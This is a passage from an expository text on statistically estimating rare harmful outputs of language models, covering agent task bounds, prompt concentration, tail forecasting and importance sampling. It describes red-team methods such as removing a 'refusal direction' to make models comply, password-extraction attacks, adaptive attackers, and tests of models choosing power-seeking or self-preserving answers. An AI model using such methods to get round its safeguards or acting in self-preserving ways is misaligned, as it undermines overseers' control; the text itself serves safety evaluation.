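An agent is much more likely to finish a task if it keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose the task has four milestones, and the agent makes 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes among the 100 attempts, and its chance is 1.8%.

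To limit the risk, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count the ways the agent could finish. With no checkpoints, a run of *k* successes can start at any of *B* − *k* + 1 attempts. Each such run has a chance no greater than the product of the milestone probabilities, so

chance of finishing ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

If the agent keeps all its progress, the first factor becomes the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *B*. If it saves its progress at only some milestones, the factor is somewhere in between.

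They apply this to a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten unassisted runs at every milestone, for a total of 40 failures per model. At 97.5% confidence, that result is compatible with a success chance of up to 8.8% at each milestone, and multiplying four such chances gives about 1 in 16,600. To keep the risk that the agent completes the whole task to at most 1%, the formula allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results allow only ten attempts.

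The gap widens as the agent gets more attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean runs if the agent loses all its progress after each failure. They need 16 million if it keeps its progress.

Most of the strength of these results comes from multiplying the four chances together. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would show only that the agent's chance of success was below 8.8%, which is over 1,400 times the product. The multiplication is valid only if the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route. Its chance of passing a milestone in deployment must also never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check this.

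A shared cause can break the second condition. Suppose a user's opening instructions give the agent everything it needs in 8.8% of deployments, and the agent fails at every step in the rest. Tests that start afresh at each milestone would find an 8.8% chance of success at each. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in 16,600, but the agent would finish the task in 8.8% of deployments, because whenever it passes one milestone it passes them all. The condition also fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if it reaches a milestone in deployment under easier conditions than the testers prepared.

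## What if failures are concentrated in a few prompts or tasks?

In the two raids on Vienna in February 1945, flak brought down 19 of 689 American aircraft on the first day and none of 470 on the second. If every aircraft had run the same risk on both days, the chance that all 19 losses would fall on the first day would have been about 1 in 22,000. Werrell attributes the difference to cloud, coordination and electronic countermeasures, which affected each raid as a whole.

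Anyone who judged Vienna's guns by the second raid alone would have badly underestimated them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.64% on each aircraft's risk when none of 470 is lost, but flak had brought down 2.8% of aircraft the day before. The rule assumes 470 independent trials, but these aircraft all flew under the same cloud. Flak brought down 229 heavy bombers over 47 raids on the city, about five per raid, and neither February raid came close to that average.

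A safety test can mislead in the same way when many of its outputs come from the same prompt.

### Many prompts or many answers

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces the failure in 1% of its outputs, and the rest never produce it. The average failure rate is then 1 in a million.

When a monitor draws a million outputs independently from all traffic, its chance of finding at least one failure depends only on the average failure rate, so it is the usual 63%.

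A tester who picks 1,000 prompts at random and samples each one 1,000 times also reads a million outputs. But the chance that those prompts include any of the dangerous ones is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. A thousand answers will almost certainly reveal a dangerous prompt if the tester has picked one, but sampling more answers to the same prompts can't reveal the dangerous prompts the tester missed.

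The table divides a million outputs between prompts and answers in five ways.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures, when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 62% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

All five tests find one failure on average. With few prompts, though, most tests find nothing and an occasional one finds a great many.

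Repeated answers are still useful when prompts are scarce. A tester who has only 1,000 prompts and samples each one once has a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Sampling each prompt 1,000 times raises that chance to about 9.5%. To reach 95% confidence, the tester could use 3 million prompts with one answer each, or 47,000 prompts with 100 answers each. The second option takes 58% more outputs.

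Concentration also weakens the conclusion we can draw from a clean test. If a million clean outputs came from only 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. This is because even if 3 in every 1,000 prompts failed every time, the test would still have a 5% chance of missing them all. Unless we assume something about how failures are spread across prompts, we have to apply the rule of three to the number of prompts instead of the number of outputs.

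### The design effect

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate from the actual sample, divided by the variance the estimate would have had from a simple random sample of the same size. With *m* answers to each prompt,

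design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the variance of a count. Independent answers would each contribute only their own variance. If answers to the same prompt are correlated, each answer also contributes *ρ* times that variance for every one of the *m* − 1 other answers in its group. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

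In the worked example, *ρ* is about 0.01. If one answer fails, its prompt must be one of the dangerous ones, so another answer to it has a 1% chance of failing too. Even this small correlation has a large effect because each answer has 999 others in its group. The design effect is about 11, so the million outputs are equivalent to about 91,000 independent ones.

The correlation between answers to the same prompt can be much higher for common behaviour. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, sampled each prompt about 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 outputs gave as much information as 407 independent outputs. By the same formula, unlimited answers to those prompts would have been equivalent to no more than about 465.

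Results on different prompts can also be correlated, for instance when the prompts ask about the same text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Miller also divides the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Extra answers to each question reduce only the second part. If every level of difficulty is equally common, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. For rare failures, the randomness is larger relative to the differences between prompts, so extra answers keep helping for longer. In the worked example, the two parts are equal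 at about 100 answers per prompt.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide to the chance of finding a failure. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 answers each, it implies a chance of 8.7% when the actual chance is 9.5%. For 10,000 prompts with 100 answers each, it implies 40% when the actual chance is 47%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the design effect describes variance, and recommends modelling the differences between prompts directly.

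Kaur gives an example of a published result that leaves the failure rate unclear. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The share of prompts that can produce a harmful response is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence. How often users receive a harmful response depends on the rate per response, but the report did not give the number of harmful responses. The four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per response in the sample was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

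Prompts written in sequence raise a similar problem. If an expert tries to break a model with a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would have to start afresh, with a different person or a different random starting point. The shells in a salvo were similarly dependent on one another because they shared an aiming error.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

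Differences between prompts can also help forecast failures. Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's probability of eliciting a failure in a small test, then used the highest values to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger deployment. This can work even if the test produces no failures, because some prompts come closer to causing one than others. Similarly, a gunner would learn more by recording how far each shell missed than by counting only kills.

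Their main method, the Gumbel-tail method, converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S* be the share of prompts that score above a given level. Among the highest scores, the method assumes that

ln *S* ≈ *a* × score + *b*

so the logarithm of *S* falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they extended the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, where *S* = 1/*n*, and converted that score back into a probability.

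Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces the remaining exponent by a third.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
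| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Subtracting 2 from the exponent each time would instead predict a failure probability of 1 at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 100 at a million. The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 1.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments used prompts asking for instructions to make one of 10 dangerous chemicals or 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues then divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each.

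Waiting for harmful answers to appear would have taken too many samples, so in most experiments the researchers used the model's next-token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it.

The paper compares the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts and so extrapolates from typical prompts as well as the worst ones. The paper gives the average errors in powers of ten, and the table shows them as factors.

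| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 240 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |

The method was usually fairly close but occasionally very wrong. Its typical error was a factor of 50, yet 72% of its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

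The typical error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. Underestimates are a particular concern because they give a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in each answer. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when they assumed that the worst prompt in the test would also be the worst in deployment. The experiment covered only substances for which no early test prompt had succeeded half the time, and its deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts.

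They also tested ordinary instructions from developers, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. For each of about 100,000 sets of instructions, they measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. On single questions, their method's average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

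A harmful output can become likely even when no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although a search for the worst prompt would find nothing remarkable. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the overall chance separately from the highest elicitation probability.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from 30% of a set of 7,725 requests, and it matched the other 70% well. Their task was easier because the set consisted of 309 distinct requests, each worded 25 ways. A random split would put some wordings of almost every request on both sides.

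### Why the extrapolation can work

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a pattern. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. One type is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a level *x* is

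1 − e^(−*ε*), where *ε* = e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*)

and *μ* and *β* are constants. When *x* is high, *ε* is tiny and 1 − e^(−*ε*) is very nearly *ε*. The logarithm of the chance is then −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *x*.

Jones and colleagues rely on an analogy with training to argue that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, since the theory does not show that they must. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the log of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the log of computing power. Taking the worst of *n* prompts is also a kind of search, and a larger *n* is like a longer one. If this search follows the same law, the scores will have a Gumbel tail. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

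Those experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, from 100 test prompts to deployments of up to 90,000. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts for a service that receives a billion a day needs to extrapolate by six. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but in one application they found that their overestimates grew the further they extrapolated.

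### A line through ten points

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the error of such a forecast into parts with different causes.

Part of the forecast error is noise from the small number of high scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as one that 1 prompt in 1,001 would exceed. About 63% of the time, the score is rarer than that. The fitted line then tends to climb too fast, and the forecast comes out too high. This probably explains some of the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. Assigning ranks differently can remove the average bias but not the scatter.

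Another part comes from curvature. If the true tail bends upwards beyond the test scores, the straight line runs below it and the forecast is too low. If the tail bends downwards, the forecast is too high.

The third part appears when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model's instructions contain a secret password and tell the model never to reveal it. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contained none, its ten highest scores came from ordinary attempts, which gave little information about the optimised ones.

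The worked example with one dangerous prompt in 10,000 is an extreme case because every other prompt has an elicitation probability of exactly zero. A test set that misses the dangerous prompts therefore has no nonzero probabilities to extrapolate from. The forecast can work only if elicitation probabilities rise gradually from one prompt to the next.

It doesn't always do so with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

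They propose training the model itself so that its worst scores fall on the line. In the password example, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But the training requires a deployment-sized set of scored prompts. The largest model they tried had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Test prompts and real prompts

So far the test and deployment prompts have come from the same source. If they come from different sources, even a very large test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur argues that all the failures could occur on a kind of prompt that makes up almost none of the test but most of the traffic. The test would then probably show no failures, and the deployed model could fail most of the time. Ruling this out requires a reason to believe that the two sets of prompts are alike.

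Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since few ordinary users ask for anything harmful. The test prompts might still be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

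The choice of prompts can change a model's estimated risk. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned random numbers into strings of tokens and measured how often those strings made models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They used several language models to define the strings, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which one they used. They present their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

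Realistic prompts give better predictions than prompts chosen for being difficult. Williams and colleagues compared their random sample of past conversations with a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. They used each set to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model. Where the rate changed by at least half, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

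Using older prompts made the predictions only modestly worse. The predicted rates were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat conversations that were two or three years old. The worst errors occurred because the simulation did not reproduce the tools and settings of the real service. Williams and colleagues calculate that if only the prompts had differed, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of 21 for calculator hacking.

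Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week under a single model. For the typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the variation between one model and the next, though some of it came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. As with the raids on Vienna, a sample from one week may not represent the next.

### Users who adapt

In Jones and colleagues' study, simulated attackers wrote all 100,000 prompts without seeing any of the model's replies. A real attacker can read a refusal and try a different prompt, and people who find a prompt that works can share it.

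Sharing a dangerous prompt can raise the failure rate even if the model doesn't change. In the worked example, one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the average failure rate is 1 in a million. If the dangerous prompt spreads until it makes up one prompt in 100, the average rate rises to 1 in 10,000. A forecast based on the old prompts would be too low by a factor of 100, even with perfect measurements of every elicitation probability.

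Ordinary users also adapt. When a model improves at a task, people give it harder versions of that task and connect it to new tools, so a more capable model may receive prompts its predecessor never received. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well old conversations would predict behaviour after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using prompts from live traffic. New kinds of prompt would then enter the sample as users began to send them. A prompt that only a few people had discovered would probably still be missing from the forecast until it became common enough to sample.

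## Can rare failures be measured with fewer samples?

A tester can measure a rare failure with far fewer samples by using importance sampling, which means drawing outputs from a source that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. The source might be a less safe version of the same model. This raises the chance that each output is a failure, much as radar and proximity fuzes raised each shell's chance of a kill. Unlike gunners, who only wanted more kills, the tester wants to know how often the original model fails, and so must give less weight to failures that the source produces more often than the original model does.

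### How reweighting works

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 10,000 attempts, a less safe version gives one 20% of the time, and the less safe version is exactly 2,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer. The tester can then sample the less safe version and count each failure as 1/2,000 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 answers contains about 200 failures, which add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate, 1 in 10,000.

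The standard error of this estimate is about 6% of the failure rate. Direct sampling from the original model would need about 250 failures for the same precision, and therefore 2.5 million answers instead of 1,000.

In practice the ratio differs from one answer to the next, so each answer needs its own weight. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that the original model writes the output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the chance that the source does. The failure rate *p* is the sum of *P*(*x*) over all failing outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

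*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

The last expression is an average over outputs from the source, in which each failure counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) and everything else counts as zero. A tester who draws *n* outputs from the source can therefore calculate

estimate of *p* = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

where the sum now runs over the sample, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, as long as the source can produce every failing output that the original model can.

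Language models suit this method because they calculate a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A tester can run an answer from the less safe version through the original and calculate the chance that the original would have written it, even if that chance is one in a trillion.

An ideal source would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, *p*, so a single output would be enough to measure it exactly. Building such a source requires already knowing *p*, so the practical methods all approximate this source.

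### How a poor source misleads

Sampling from a less safe version of a model can produce plenty of failures and still give the wrong failure rate for the original model. This can happen when the original gives two kinds of harmful answers to a request and the less safe version greatly favours one of them.

| Kind of harmful answer | Chance in the original | Chance in the source | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
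| Vague instructions | 2 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0001 |
| Detailed instructions | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |

The true failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. But 90% of samples of 1,000 answers from the source contain no detailed instructions and give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. Most of the other samples contain one answer with detailed instructions. That answer has 8,000 times the weight of a vague one, so it raises the estimate to about eight times the true rate. The average of the estimates over many samples is the true rate, but almost none of the individual estimates are close to it.

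A tester would have trouble noticing the problem, because the sample usually contains about 200 failures with equal weights and the calculated standard error is only 6%. If the source could never write detailed instructions, even an unlimited sample would not correct the estimate.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) made a model's coding failures increasingly common and reweighted 1,024 outputs at each setting to estimate its original failure rate. At one strong setting, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate at a slightly milder setting, and that answer did not appear in the sample from the stronger one.

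Long outputs make the weights less stable. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that small differences at each token multiply over the whole output. If the original model is 5% more likely than the source to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight of the output is about 17,000.

Drawing some of the sample from the original model limits how large the weights can get. If a tenth of the outputs come from it, *Q*(*x*) is at least a tenth of *P*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 10. However, this does not make a neglected kind of failure appear any sooner. The detailed instructions in the example had a weight of only 0.8, well below the limit.

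### An earlier attempt with single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on a much simpler problem. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token. The prompts were random strings of a given type, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts of each type to learn the true rates, then selected tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate those rates with about 65,000 runs.

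Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searched for prompts that made the chosen token likely and reweighted the results. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or final scores on ordinary prompts, then extrapolated to the point where the chosen token would score highest, so they did not need to find a prompt that produced it. Importance sampling gave the better estimates, though all four methods did at least slightly better than direct sampling.

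Wu and Hilton still saw a case for methods that don't require an example of the failure. If a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, any particular output is extremely rare. Finding an input that produces it is practically impossible, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such methods could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour.

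The results also looked better than they would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know.

Later methods can measure failures in whole answers from models with billions of parameters. Most of them fix the prompt and average over the many answers a model might give, whereas Wu and Hilton averaged over random prompts to a model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt.

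### A deliberately less safe model

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how likely each of five models was to answer each of 313 requests harmfully. They drew the samples from a version of the model whose internal activity they altered as it ran. To find what to alter, they recorded the model's activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a "refusal direction", a pattern associated with refusing. Partly removing it made the model more willing to comply.

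Removing more of the pattern produces more failures, but it makes the answers less like the original model's, so the weights vary more. To keep the source close to the original, Angell and colleagues could blend the two models' probabilities at each token, and could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. The switch helps because later tokens then have the same probability under the source and the original, so they don't change the weight. They chose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them.

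Estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000.

The evidence is weakest for the lowest rates, where using fewer samples matters most. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 outputs contains one failure on average, so it is a poor check on an estimate from importance sampling. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the direct sample contained no failures. For one request to the model Phi-4, importance sampling gave an estimate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

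They also tested milder faults, using 20 innocuous but leading prompts per fault to estimate how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer fault.

Even an accurate failure rate for one wording of a request may be far from the rate for another. Phi-4 was estimated to have about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording. Estimates for many wordings could still improve forecasts based on the highest elicitation probabilities, because each estimate counts every harmful answer instead of one chosen sentence.

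### One greedy answer against 10,000 random ones

Angell and colleagues' comparison of one answer per request with 10,000 does not depend on importance sampling. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer for each of the five models.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
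| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in how the model chose its words as well as in the number of answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time and may never produce a harmful answer that random sampling would produce 40% of the time. Comparing one random answer with 10,000 random answers would be cleaner. Angell and colleagues found that the share rose steadily as they drew more random answers, so repetition matters, but the table can't show how much of the increase between columns comes from repetition.

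Mistakes by the judge may also have inflated the second column. Angell and colleagues used a language model to decide which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

### Reaching rarer failures

Angell and colleagues' source depends on examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to collect if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by training a copy of the model to fail. Their method needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to the failure, and they adjust the copy's weights to increase that score. They also penalise the copy for moving away from the original, and strengthen the penalty when a few outputs begin to dominate the estimate.

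The tests of the method covered more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. Where the reference values were most reliable, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of runs came within a factor of 16 of the reference value, on average. The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, such as the presence of particular tokens. It may be harder to devise a useful score for harmful advice from a large model.

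Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause partway through the outputs and use the model's internal activity to identify the beginnings that seem most likely to lead to a failure. They then generate more of their samples from those beginnings.

This can save samples. Suppose one beginning in 100 is dangerous, and one in 100 continuations of a dangerous beginning is a failure, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who writes 1,000 beginnings gets about ten dangerous ones. Continuing each of those 100 times gives 1,000 full outputs and about ten failures. Each failure counts as 1/100 because its beginning was continued 100 times, so the ten failures total 0.1. Dividing that by the 1,000 original beginnings gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about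 100,000 outputs to find ten failures. But the tester has to recognise the dangerous beginnings, and could easily miss a failure that follows an ordinary one.

### Learning which questions fail

Importance sampling can also be used to choose the prompts. Kim and colleagues wrote school mathematics questions as templates with changeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered around particular values. In one template about juggling balls, questions with the fraction 2/7 accounted for 82% of failures by the model gpt-oss-20b. The template had 31 possible fractions, so questions with 2/7 failed about 25 times as often as average.

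Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. It starts with every value equally likely. After each round of questions, it makes the values that appeared in failures somewhat more likely, using weights to correct for the uneven choice of questions. After ten rounds, they mixed the learned distribution with 10 to 50% of the original one to limit the weights, then estimated the failure rate.

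The largest reduction in samples was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most of the others were between 1-fold and 17-fold. The reduction depended heavily on how many of the model's answers went into each majority vote. On that same template, it was almost nothing with four answers per vote, 2.75-fold with eight and 156-fold with sixteen. A larger vote removes accidental mistakes and leaves those the model makes consistently, which are more concentrated.

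Kim and colleagues checked the estimates by repeating the sampling 100 times and counting how often the 99% intervals contained a reference rate. They reported savings only for settings where the intervals contained it about 99% of the time. But they picked the most efficient sample sizes after seeing the results, so someone choosing in advance would probably save less. The repeated tests drew from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question instead of generating new ones.

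The lowest failure rate the paper measured was about 17 in 100,000, higher than the one in 100,000 implied by "five-nines" in its title. The method changes its sampling distribution only after a round of sampling that finds a failure, so ordinary sampling has to find the first one. It also needs failures to cluster around values that a tester can list, and it is easier to list numbers for a mathematics question than everything people might ask a chatbot. Its advantage is that it needs no access to the model's internal workings.

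### Measuring where failures are common

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, measures a failure where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare. It needs versions of a model from before and after a round of safety training. One of their tests asked Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison took. The model failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test.

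The first step is to amplify the failure by reversing the effect of the training. For each possible next token,

log *P*ₐ = log *P*(before) + *a* × [log *P*(before) − log *P*(after)] + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting *a* to −1 gives the model after training, and 0 gives the model before it. Positive values continue in the same direction, past the earlier model, and should make the failure more common.

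The next step is to decide how far to amplify. The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line at first, then flattens as failures become very common. ALE estimates where the straight part ends by measuring how far the amplified model's word choices have moved from the earlier model's. Nobody has to judge any outputs at this stage. In the secret-code test, this gave *a* = 4.5.

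Finally, the tester judges about 1,000 outputs at that setting. In the secret-code test, 124 of 1,024 were failures, a rate of 12%. To extrapolate, the tester also needs the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its relative growth rate is the average of those probabilities' relative growth rates, weighted by how often each output occurs. The tester can calculate this growth rate with respect to *a* for each sampled failure and average the results to get the slope.

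Suppose the slope implies that the failure rate falls fivefold each time *a* falls by 1. Extrapolating from *a* = 4.5 to 0 then gives a rate of 1 in 11,500 before training, and extrapolating to −1 gives 1 in 58,000 after training. The effect of a small error in the slope grows with the distance extrapolated. If the true drop is 5.5-fold per step, the estimated rate after training is about 70% too high.

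Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Some of the target rates were as low as a few in 100,000. In the secret-code test, an earlier form of the analysis used four levels of amplification and 87 times fewer outputs than direct counting. ALE needed a quarter as many judged outputs as that earlier form, though its search for the right setting used additional unjudged ones. Pernice and Aranguri had already extrapolated from a less safe variant of the smaller Qwen 3 4B, and they reported the saving in their paper's title, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

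Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted outputs along the same path, using Angell and colleagues' selection rule to choose the setting. For short pieces of code, where failures took one form, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 instead of 1.36. It needed about four times as many judged outputs but a similar number of outputs in total. ALE's main advantage over reweighting is therefore that fewer outputs have to be judged, which matters most when the judge is a person or a slow test.

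Extrapolation did better on complete functions whose failures took forms that the amplified model rarely wrote. In one case, reweighting ALE's sample gave a rate about 77 times too low, while extrapolation gave one 31% too high. But extrapolation also had large errors, including one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high.

ALE depends on the straight line continuing beyond the range the tester can observe. Reichherzer and colleagues set it to give no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs failed, but they added this rule after seeing the direct counts for a case in which ALE would have been wrong by factors of 11 and 71. They tested only one model, on short coding tasks. They also needed the probabilities from both versions, and a failure that the safety training had made rarer.

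### Targeted sampling of real traffic

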